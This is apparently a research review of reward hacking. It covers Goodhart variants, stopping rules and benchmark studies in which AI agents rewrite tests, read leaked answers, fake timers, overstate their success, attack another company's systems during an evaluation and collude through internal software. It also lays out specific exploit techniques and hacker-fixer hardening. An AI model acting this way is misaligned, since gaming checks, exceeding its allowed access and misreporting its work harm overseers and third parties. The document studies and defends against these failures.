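Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training before true performance falls. The designers first estimate the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and true rewards, ignoring differences that no policy can affect. During training, they track how much the proxy return rises per unit of movement, and stop when this rate drops below sin θ times the steepest possible rate.

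For the robot, the angle is 60 degrees, so the fraction is 87%. Replacing idle time with tidying increases the proxy return at the full rate, but replacing mopping with tidying increases it at only half that rate. The rule therefore stops training as soon as the idle time runs out, when the true return is at its peak of 13. If the designers had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 25 degrees, the fraction would have been 42%, and training would have continued to the end.

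The rule can also stop too early, because it protects against every possible true reward within the chosen angle. Suppose an hour of mopping is really worth 1 and an hour of tidying 1.5. The best true return is then 15, from ten hours of tidying, but a designer who still allowed for an angle of 60 degrees would stop at 13.5.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented a fall every time but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. That loss may be acceptable for a medical device but not for a game-playing agent. The rule also requires an estimate of how often the policy takes each action in each state, which is noisy and takes a lot of computation for large systems.

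### Four curves under output selection

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the true reward can change as selection becomes stronger. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They call a fall followed by a rise "reward grokking".

How true performance changes with optimisation depends on how good the answers are at each level of the proxy's ranking. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy match the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. If the faulty region is the top 5%, best-of-n picks an answer from it 40% of the time with 10 answers and 92% of the time with 50. A carefully tuned, softer form of selection, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer, helped most when there were more answers to choose from. From about 50 answers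 onwards, it earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for best-of-n and some similar methods, the true reward can change direction at most once as optimisation increases. If so, a designer who found a peak could be sure that it was the only one. But the theorem seems to need a further condition. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if the proxy ranks it between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward then rises from 0.40 for one answer to 0.61 for the best of three, falls to 0.05 for the best of 50, and rises again to 0.95 for the best of 3,000.

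True performance ends well in this example, but it would fall at high n if the proxy ranked bad answers at the very top. Evidence from moderate selection therefore can't rule out a decline at much higher n. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the peak also needs true scores for a sample of answers, so it helps only when designers have an independent measure of quality.

### Why some declines are sudden

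This is compatible with the phase transitions that Pan and colleagues found in traffic and epidemic control. A small improvement in an agent's skill can make a very different policy the most rewarding.

Suppose the cleaning robot can hide the clutter only by performing 20 movements correctly in a row, and a failed attempt earns nothing under either reward. Cleaning earns 8 under both rewards, while successful hiding earns a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of 2. If the robot performs each movement correctly 98% of the time, it succeeds in hiding the clutter 67% of the time. Trying to hide it therefore earns an average proxy reward of 6.7, less than the 8 for cleaning, so the robot cleans. At 99%, it would succeed 82% of the time and earn an average of 8.2, so it switches to hiding. Its average proxy reward rises by only 0.2, but its average true reward drops from 8 to 1.6.

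An engineer who measured the true reward at 95%, 97% and 98% would find the robot cleaning rather than hiding the clutter each time, and no curve fitted to those results would predict the drop in true reward. Measuring how often the robot could hide the clutter if it tried would be more useful, because that rate rises steadily before the drop.

Karwowski and colleagues show that a small change in the reward can also cause a jump. In the earlier example, if the proxy rewards tidying at 1.01 and mopping at 1, the agent spends ten hours tidying. Lowering the reward for tidying to 0.99 makes it spend ten hours mopping instead.

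The smooth curves that Gao and colleagues fitted may partly result from averaging over many prompts. If each prompt has its own exploit that becomes reachable at a different level of optimisation, many sudden drops in performance can average out to a gradual decline. Gao and colleagues also warn that policies able to manipulate the proxy might break the trends.

### A retreat and then a rebound

The rate of hacking can fall during training and then rise again. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. They deliberately allowed the models to rewrite the function that ran the tests, but never suggested it. Code earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

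For about the first ten steps of training, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because the new tests usually checked for particular results and the models' programs failed those too. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. They then went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements, so any program passed. This kind of hacking dominated the rest of training. Both models followed this pattern in all five repetitions, each with a different random seed.

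An engineer who checked the models at step 20 would have seen hacking become less common and might have concluded that the problem was going away without intervention.

Wu and Tang argue that the rebound happened because honest solutions earned too little reward. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved fewer of them and still returned to hacking. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

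They suggest that during the period of honest work, the models also learned what a passing program looks like, which made their later hacks more effective. A simpler explanation is that rewriting the tests to print something was rare at first but nearly always earned the full reward, so training kept making it more likely. If a hack starts with odds of 1 in 10,000 and the odds double at every step, it appears in about 1% of attempts after 7 steps, 45% after 13 and 93% after 17. Someone who looked at a few dozen attempts every ten steps would think the hack had appeared suddenly, even though its odds had grown at a constant rate.

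Wu and Tang also used pairs of ordinary sentences unrelated to programming to identify a pattern of activity inside the models associated with taking shortcuts. This pattern grew stronger as hacking became more common, and it distinguished hacked attempts from the others very well. It could help engineers notice hacking they hadn't anticipated, but it may give little advance warning because it strengthens along with the hacking.

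These results come from two small models in a setting built to make hacking possible, so the step numbers won't carry over to other systems.

### Distance does not rank danger

Many of these results measure optimisation by how far a policy has moved from its starting point. This works reasonably well for a single method and proxy, but a larger distance doesn't always mean greater danger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimising a language model: training its weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising the prompt it receives with every task.

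Wahi gives a small counterexample in which the policy closer to the starting model exploits the proxy's error more. The starting model chooses equally often among three worthless outputs, and the proxy mistakenly gives the second one a score of 1 instead of 0. A policy that chooses them with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15% has a KL divergence of 0.280 from the starting model, but it lowers the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. A policy with probabilities of 33%, 40% and 27% has a KL divergence of only 0.013, but it raises the average overestimate to 0.40 because it chooses the second output more often.

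Distance can still limit how much worse the error gets. If the proxy's error on every output lies within a range of width W, then

change in average error ≤ W × √(KL/2)

If the error has a range of width 1 and the KL divergence is 0.02, the average error can change by at most 0.1. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't determine which of two policies is worse.

In a larger example, Wahi uses five possible outputs and simple mathematical stand-ins for the three methods. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, and the other overrates a worthless output that the model already produces half the time. The table shows the average true reward, which is 0.31 before optimisation.

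| Method | Proxy overrates rare outputs | Proxy overrates a common output |
|---|---|---|
| Weight training | Peaks at 0.67, ends at 0.40 | Ends at 0.09 |
| Output selection | Peaks at 0.68, ends at 0.10 | Ends at 0.00 |
| Prompt revision | Ends at 0.60 | Ends at 0.04 |

Prompt revision looks safe with the first proxy because the changes it can make are too limited to concentrate on the rare outputs. With the second proxy, its final true performance is lower than weight training's and almost as low as output selection's. The helpful prompt's KL divergence from the starting policy is about 1.2, while the harmful prompt's is only about 0.4. The final values depend on where Wahi stopped each method, so they don't show which method is most dangerous in general.

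Wahi also describes a production system in which an AI judge checked another model's reasons for identifying defects. One revision of the prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision in identifying defects didn't change. This is one case, and Wahi reports no new experiments with language models, but it shows how abruptly a proxy score can rise when a single edit affects every later answer.

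Engineers can read a revised prompt, unlike a network's weights, but they can't easily tell from the text how much the model's behaviour will change. One short instruction can change nearly every output, so limiting the number of edits is a poor substitute for limiting KL divergence.

Improving the judge may not be easy either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports six rounds of rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its verdicts closer to those of human experts. The improvement levelled off, and fixed rules outside the judge worked better.

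## How often current AI agents exploit flawed scoring

Most of the agents described so far trained on rewards that researchers knew to be flawed. Companies now sell AI agents for ordinary software and research work. These agents are language models that can run programs, edit files and use the web. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often these finished agents exploit a loophole when they come across one. The figures range from 0% to 100%, largely because the groups counted different things.

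### A model that cheated on some tasks and rarely on others

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do without human help. The model reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually did it in every run of one of those tasks.

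In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code had already calculated the correct answer, so o3 wrote a program that found that answer in memory and returned it. The program also interfered with the timer, which made it look almost infinitely fast. METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function there, but adds that the tasks may also have been harder.

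When METR asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. METR also tried different instructions on another task, with 20 runs for each. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results. o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended, and 70% when told not to reward hack. The difference between 70% and 80% is only two runs, so the main finding is that none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

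o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. METR treats the hacking as evidence of what o3 learned during training, on the assumption that the training tasks resembled the tests. The same applies to the other tests of finished agents below.

### Shortcuts hidden in data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on small machine learning tasks, each with an optional shortcut. Each agent received training data and a public test set, and had to write a program that scored well on the public set. The researchers then ran the program on a hidden test set where the shortcut didn't work.

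In one task, each row of data came from an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict was

target = signal from the features + the entity's own offset + noise

If one device's targets are always 3 units higher than its features suggest, a program can use the average of that device's training targets to predict its rows in the public test very accurately. This fails on the hidden test, where every device is new and has an unknown offset. The second task put near-copies of the test rows in the training data. In the third, the labels were random, with even odds, so a program that didn't exploit the scoring would average only 50% accuracy.

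AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. The judges classified 46.8% of its other runs as reward hacking.

The task mattered as much as the model. Agents hacked in 82.5% of runs with overlapping entities, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. The coin-flip figure depends on a lenient rule. Agents often read the test labels, which their instructions forbade, and used them to choose between programs, but the judges were told not to count this as hacking if the final program didn't contain the leak and did no better than chance on the hidden test.

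In half of the runs, the prompt warned against leaked data, duplicates and overlapping entities. This lowered the average hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.

The 54.0% measured with the warning is better evidence of cheating than the 60.2% measured without it, because the agents learned only from the warning that their programs had to work on new devices. Without it, the prompt's only stated goal was a high public score, and averaging a device's past results is a sensible method if the same devices will appear again.

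### Opening a folder that holds the answers

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) avoided the need for judges in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They took 89 tasks that agents complete by typing commands, and added a folder containing each task's solution and tests. A monitor recorded every time an agent opened one of these files. The table gives the percentage of runs in which an agent did so, under increasingly specific instructions.

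| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "There may be a leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

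The column headings paraphrase the instructions. Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but usually doesn't know which loophole it will find.

They describe all these rates as lower bounds on reward hacking, since the monitor would miss other kinds of cheating. But opening a file isn't always cheating. A note in the folder explained the files' purpose but didn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The rates are firm lower bounds on cheating only where the instructions clearly ruled out opening the files. They also apply only to tasks where the agent can access the answers.

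Warnings worked much better here than in BAITBENCH. Even the vaguest one roughly halved the rate for four of the five models. This may be because an agent can easily tell whether it is opening a solution file, whereas deciding whether a pattern in data is legitimate takes judgement. The models also differed between the two tests, so this comparison is only suggestive. Even a clear rule left some room for evasion. When told not to read the folder, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that it could still execute the files inside.

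### Why 314 out of 456 is not a rate

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded runs, or 69%. Because of how the runs were chosen, this figure doesn't measure how common reward hacking is, although the paper calls it prevalence.

Zheng and colleagues started with more than 31,000 public runs from three benchmarks. They kept runs on fixed versions of the tasks, with complete records of the agent's actions, the result and the scoring. Three people then reviewed each record independently. The collection deliberately includes both exploits that arose naturally and exploits that someone had prompted an agent to attempt. The researchers describe no random sampling.

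Two of the benchmarks, SkillsBench and ClawsBench, supplied 31,482 of the original runs but only 73 of the 456 records. Hacking occurred in 62 of those 73 records. Nobody labelled the other 31,409 runs for this study, so the hacking rate across these two benchmarks could be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100%. The remaining 383 records came from Terminal-Bench 3, and 252 of them involved hacking.

The collection is much more useful for studying how hacking happens. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Agents usually did some legitimate work before trying to hack. In the planted folders, by contrast, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, presumably because opening a nearby file takes much less preparation than building an exploit.

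The human reviewers also had evidence that an AI judge might lack. When Zheng and colleagues gave a model only the task, the agent's transcript and the result, it correctly classified 36% of 40 sampled runs. It missed most of the exploits and flagged many legitimate runs as exploits.

### Why the figures cannot be averaged

Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating, the models hacked 78% to 100% of the time. On EvilGenie, a set of programming problems, they hacked at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three models but hacked least often on ImpossibleBench. An average of these results would depend mainly on how many tasks of each type it included.

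| Study | What counts as a hack | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Cheating found by a monitor and confirmed by people | o3's runs on HCAST | 0.7% |
| Prasad and colleagues | A final program that uses the shortcut | Runs with a planted shortcut | 20.8% to 76.1%, by model |
| Roth and colleagues | Any access to planted files | Runs with the vaguest warning | 11.8% to 59.8%, by model |
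| Zheng and colleagues | An attempted or successful exploit | Selected records | 69% |

The rate of cheating depends on whether it is calculated over all runs or only successful ones. Rogero cites a review in which the software company Cursor examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that the model had retrieved a known answer, instead of working it out, in 63% of its successful solutions. If an agent solves 40 of 100 problems and looks up 25 of those answers, it has cheated in about 63% of its successes but only 25% of its runs.

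Rogero also cites METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), work on the Frontier Risk Report included access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This access makes the evidence unusually valuable, but the 80% rate on one set of tasks is a poor guide to other work.

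The evidence closest to ordinary use comes from the research organisation Transluce, which in August 2026 examined real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that both were common, and that nearly 2% of sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. But an agent that lies to its user may not be gaining any reward, so this figure measures a somewhat different problem from exploiting flawed scoring.

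The benchmarks also differ on whether stronger models hack more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models, and ImpossibleBench found the same, except among Claude models. SpecBench found that stronger models hacked less.

### Does reinforcement learning cause the behaviour?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. Every task had an honest solution. One task, finding certain entries in a large log, took about eight steps to solve honestly. Instead, o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the task had not mentioned and finished in two steps.

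Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same design and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly to imitate examples, but trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3 hacked 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, and the gap was similar in all four families of tasks.

Thaman calls this an observational comparison because the two models differ in everything that happened after the initial training. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning but also lacked the supervised training that can teach a model to behave like a helpful assistant. Either difference could have raised its exploit rate. A cleaner test would compare copies of one model, saved throughout reinforcement learning, on the same tasks.

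Thaman finds the same pattern at other companies. GPT-4o hacked 0.9% of the time, while four OpenAI reasoning models hacked between 6.8% and 11.8%. The Anthropic comparison is weaker because it treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%) as more of a reasoning model than the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.0%). The newer model hacked less, which suggests that later training can reduce hacking even if reinforcement learning tends to increase it.

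Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The models were shown images with questions and had to answer the harmless ones and refuse the risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A second reward also compared the response with a reference answer. A much larger model judged which responses were good.

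With the first reward, the smallest model hacked in 42.6% of its responses, usually by refusing harmless questions. To separate new failures from old ones, Yao and colleagues also calculated the hacking rate among only those responses that earned more reward than the starting model's:

newly rewarded failure rate = P(hack | reward rose after training)

In several experiments this was higher than the overall hacking rate, and they conclude that reinforcement learning was creating failures.

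The newly rewarded failure rate doesn't quite show how many failures training introduced. Suppose training raises the reward on 40 of 100 questions, and 24 of those 40 responses are hacks, which gives a rate of 60%. But the starting model may already have wrongly refused 20 of those 24 questions, in a less tidy form that earned less reward. In that case, only 4 of the failures are new, and training just made the other 20 refusals tidier.

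Their comparison of the largest model's responses before and after reinforcement learning is more convincing. With the first reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the later responses as worse. With the second, it rated 26.4% as worse, and average quality rose slightly. Reinforcement learning therefore did cause damage here, but the amount depended on the reward. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the judge came from the same model family as the models it judged.

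Rogero reports that in Højmark and colleagues' experiment, o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as training went on. But only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to hack.

Similar failures can also occur without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a 2018 study that used ordinary supervised training to teach networks to detect pneumonia from labelled chest scans. The networks partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken a scan, which the training rewarded because some hospitals had more cases. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

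Together, these results make it likely that reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks raises the rate of hacking, but none of them gives a general estimate of by how much.

### When cheating spoils a measure of ability

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Rogero, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

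The horizon depends on how the evaluator scores a cheat. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. If cheats count as failures, its success rate is 40% and its horizon is probably below eight hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is probably above eight hours. If the evaluator drops the three cheats, the rate is 57%.

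Evaluators can count a cheated attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or drop it, but none of these choices is clearly right. Counting it as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. Dropping it makes the remaining tasks unrepresentative if the model cheats mainly on hard ones. METR did not consider its results a robust measure of Sol's abilities.

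### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said later that month that the attack happened during a model evaluation.

Citing OpenAI's announcement and a METR investigation published in August, Rogero writes that the agents acted autonomously and attacked several other victims. They were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests.

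Whether this attack counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Breaking into another company's systems doesn't itself raise a score, but it can be a step towards raising one. Zheng and colleagues count an attempt to use a forbidden route even if it fails, so they would probably include the attack. Prasad and colleagues count only what ends up in the final submission, so their definition would exclude an attack that never affected one.

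The attack also harmed Hugging Face, which would have had to deal with it even if the attack had not changed any of the agents' scores. The scoring left out this harm, just as it leaves out the vase that Amodei and colleagues' robot knocks over while moving a box.

Training may have contributed to the incident. According to a conference talk by Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, which Rogero cites, OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software system for more than two months. They first used it to exchange messages and later had administrator access. OpenAI noticed only when a system crashed in early July. It removed the access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate. Rogero argues that training had reinforced this cooperation. That is plausible if cooperating raised the models' scores, but testing it would require comparing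 them with similar models that never had the opportunity to cooperate.

### How the four classifications handle these cases

For most of these cases, the most useful way to classify them is by the part of the system the agent exploited. This separates leaked solution files from scorers that an agent can alter, which engineers can fix separately. Thaman cut hacking from 6.5% to 0.8% by restricting file access, protecting the scoring and checking each step, with almost no change in the rate of successful work. Zheng and colleagues estimate that running the scorer in a separate environment would have removed 82% to 95% of the vulnerable tasks in four of their seven categories.

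But an exploit often passes through several parts. In 110 of the episodes that Zheng and colleagues studied, the first and last weaknesses in the chain were different, and in 106 of these they belonged to different categories. Separating the scorer also doesn't fix a test that accepts the wrong thing. In one task, an agent downloaded the hidden labels from a public website and submitted clusters copied from them, and the scorer, working as designed, gave it full marks. The Hugging Face attack fits this view even less well, because it mostly harmed systems outside the evaluation.

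The error in the reward explains BAITBENCH better. Its public score measures performance only on familiar entities, but the designers want programs that work on new ones. This is a scope error in Pan and colleagues' terms. Looking for an error in the reward explains less when o3 changes the scoring code, because the original rule may have been sound.

The statistical view fits the coin-flip task. With 100 rows of data, the public test has 20. If 100 programs guess at random, the best has about an 88% chance of getting at least 15 of the 20 right, though each would average 50% on new data. Choosing the top scorer therefore selects for luck, which is regressional Goodhart. With 20,000 test rows, the best of the 100 would usually score only about 51%. But the statistical view can't explain why telling GPT-5.6 Sol not to open solution files reduced its rate from 34.5% to zero.

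What a model has learned matters more there and also helps explain why o3 kept hacking in tests that gave it no reward. However, it is hard to tell from these benchmarks which disposition a model learned. If a model hacks nearly every time on ImpossibleBench and almost never on EvilGenie, no single number can measure its tendency to cheat. It could have a habit that only some tasks trigger, or a general strategy that it uses only when honest work looks too difficult. Thaman's results offer some support for the second explanation. All 13 models hacked more often on harder versions of the tasks, which had the same loopholes but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly. Two of those models had never hacked on the standard versions.

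## Whether a classification can predict failures before training

A classification could help a designer before training by naming the failure to expect, estimating how much damage it will do, or suggesting a repair. A classification that does one of these well may not do the others. In the highway simulation, classifying the proxy as an ontological error leads to a good repair, which is to measure commute time instead of velocity. But a designer can't predict from that label that the agent will park its cars on the ramp, or how long the passengers will wait there.

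In a fair test of prediction, someone would examine the reward and the environment, write down the expected failure, and only then train the agent. Pan and colleagues' nine proxies allow a useful approximation of this test, because a reader can assign each one to a class without seeing the results.

### What nine proxies can show

The true reward fell for one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. A designer might use these results to form a rule that misweighting is harmless and the other errors are harmful. This rule gives the correct outcome for seven of the nine proxies, compared with five if the designer always predicts harm.

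But the rule comes from the same nine results it explains. If the five harmful results fell on the nine proxies at random, at most one would still fall on a misweighting a sixth of the time. The rule's advantage also depends on how the researchers increased optimisation power. If we count the Riverraid proxy that did harm only after longer training as harmful, two of the four misweightings were harmful. The rule is then right for six of the nine proxies, the same number as predicting harm for every proxy.

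Nine cases would be too few to estimate the rate of harmful results reliably, even if they were a random sample. With one harmful result in four cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from below 1% to about 81%. With three in four, it runs from 19% to 99%.

The rewards also weren't a random sample, because Pan and colleagues designed the flaws and chose how severe to make them. Different weights could have produced a very different rate. Estimating a general rate would require a sample of rewards that people intended to work, written before anyone knew how training would turn out.

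The classes were no better at predicting severity. Of the four ontological errors, two led to a sudden fall in true reward, one to a fall that was not sudden, and one to no fall.

### Combining two classifications

If the error in the reward predicts little by itself, it might help to combine it with the statistical relation between proxy and goal. Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, tried to connect an existing classification of specification problems to the four Goodhart variants. They describe a chain of five specifications:

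- the *ideal* specification, a perfect description of what the designer wants;
- the *model* specification, the best proxy that the chosen form of reward can express;
- the *design* specification, the objective the designer actually states;
- the *implementation* specification, the code that runs;
- the *revealed* specification, the objective that the agent's behaviour suggests.

Each gap between neighbouring specifications has its own kind of problem.

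| Gap | Problem | Goodhart variant |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The form of the reward can't express the whole goal | Regressional |
| Model to design | Specification gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | Tampering | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | Failures of robustness, such as unsafe exploration | None |

The second row covers two different situations. In the boat-racing game, following the course is only a local maximum of the proxy. Small changes to that behaviour lower the score, but circling through the targets scores higher. In the vase example, the intended behaviour earns the highest proxy reward, but the robot earns just as much if it also breaks the vase. Many policies earn this same reward, and most of them are worse than the intended one.

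Krakovna and Kumar illustrate tampering with a game in which the agent should deliver diamonds but can change the reward function so that it also rewards rocks. The agent's reward then rises even though it delivers no more diamonds.

The mapping is fairly useful for finding repairs. For extremal problems, the designer can take the proxy less literally, for example by treating it as uncertain or adding a penalty for side effects. For tampering, the designer can remove the agent's incentive to alter the reward.

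A classification is much less useful for predicting failures than for describing them afterward. To predict that the boat will game its reward, a designer has to know that some policy scores higher than finishing the race. The designers of the boat's reward had overlooked this, and the classification offers no way to find such a policy. Tampering is easier to anticipate because an engineer can check before training whether the agent has access to the code that computes its reward.

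Krakovna and Kumar thought a badly chosen form of reward might cause systematic errors, which would make the first gap extremal as well as regressional. They also couldn't assign adversarial Goodhart to a single gap, since an adversary can exploit any difference between the ideal and the implementation.

One of the two authors later reviewed the post, still endorsed the mapping, and said that writing it had clarified the concepts. But the post drew few comments, and the author concluded that connecting different maps of safety problems was less valuable than expected. The lack of comments suggests that few researchers wanted such a mapping, but it is only weak evidence about whether the mapping is correct. A better reason for doubt is that the post's examples were already familiar, so they don't test whether the mapping can predict a new failure.

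### Checking a reward against obvious preferences

A designer can sometimes find a serious flaw in a reward without classifying it, by checking whether the reward ranks two outcomes correctly when one is obviously better. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applies this check and seven others to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars. Researchers intended these rewards to work, so they are better evidence about ordinary practice than proxies designed to fail.

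Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. If a reward gives 10 points per kilometre and subtracts 20 for a crash, then on a 10-kilometre trip the crashing car earns 50 − 20 = 30 points and the parked car earns 0. Of the nine published rewards for which the researchers could estimate both totals, seven gave the crashing car the higher total.

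Another check measures how much risk a reward tolerates. If p is the probability of completing the trip, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip. If we raise the crash penalty to 100, a crash halfway earns −50 and a successful trip earns 100, so the two sides are equal when p is one third. That means one successful trip for every two crashes, or one crash every 10 kilometres. This reward passes the first check, but it still gives a positive average reward to any car that crashes less often than that.

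None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest of them, a policy could still be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for such a driver. One of the nine came from a racing video game, for which real-world standards are inappropriate.

A realistic crash penalty might teach an inexperienced agent never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a better policy, or using a small penalty at first and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Both approaches leave the reward the designers care about unchanged.

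These checks don't show what a trained car will do. A skilful agent may drive safely even when crashing earns more than staying parked, provided that reaching the destination earns more than either. The flaw matters when the agent can't complete the trip reliably, for instance in severe weather, because setting out will still earn more than staying parked.

Other checks cover how the designers wrote the reward. In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward included a term for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One team reported that its cars didn't take the best path around a racetrack, partly because they always steered towards the middle.

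All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues think trial and error may be why they saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes. However, a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training used during tuning. The researchers suspect designers usually train longer after settling on a reward, which is when a hidden flaw is most likely to matter.

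### Searching for exploits

Designers can ask a capable model to look for loopholes instead of trying to imagine them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work by typing commands. They told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass each task's automatic check without doing the task, and didn't show them the checking code.

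The models produced 4,848 passing attempts. An AI judge classified about three quarters of these as hacks and the rest as legitimate solutions. The hacks occurred in 323 tasks, or 16% of the total. The researchers reviewed the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false positives.

The 16% figure is the share of tasks that at least one model hacked when told to try, so it isn't comparable with the rates at which agents hack unprompted. It is also a minimum, since a better search might find more hackable tasks.

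A search of this kind produces much more specific predictions than a classification does. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The models found three ways to cheat: installing empty packages with the right names, running a dummy process that looked like the display, and replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. An engineer who knows about these exploits can block them.

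Zhong and colleagues also automated the repairs. One model attacks the check, a second changes the check to block the attack, and a third tries to solve the task honestly, to make sure a real solution still passes. They ran this loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then attacked the repaired checks with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stronger model's attack success rate fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics chips, and from 39% to 17% on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench.

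Giving the attacking model access to the checking code helped it find stranger exploits. KernelBench compares the speed of a submitted program with that of a reference program. One attacker with the code found the reference program in memory and made it do useless work, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Models without the code never found this trick in 49 attempts on the same task. A designer who searches for exploits without showing the attacker the code could therefore miss one that a long training run might find.

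Repairing the Terminal Bench checks lowered the pass rate of honest solutions from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, the researchers saved time by testing each repair against a single reference solution, and the final check rejected every honest solution from the stronger model until they loosened it. A check that strict would be a poor training reward, because an agent could do the work properly and get no reward.

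Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the check. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but deleting the file without overwriting it leaves the same evidence inside the test environment.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Designers who can't predict a failure may still catch it before deployment. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, Polynomaly, to test this. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have judged acceptable, and an unfamiliar policy trained on a flawed reward. It must classify the unfamiliar policy as problematic or not, without access to the true reward.

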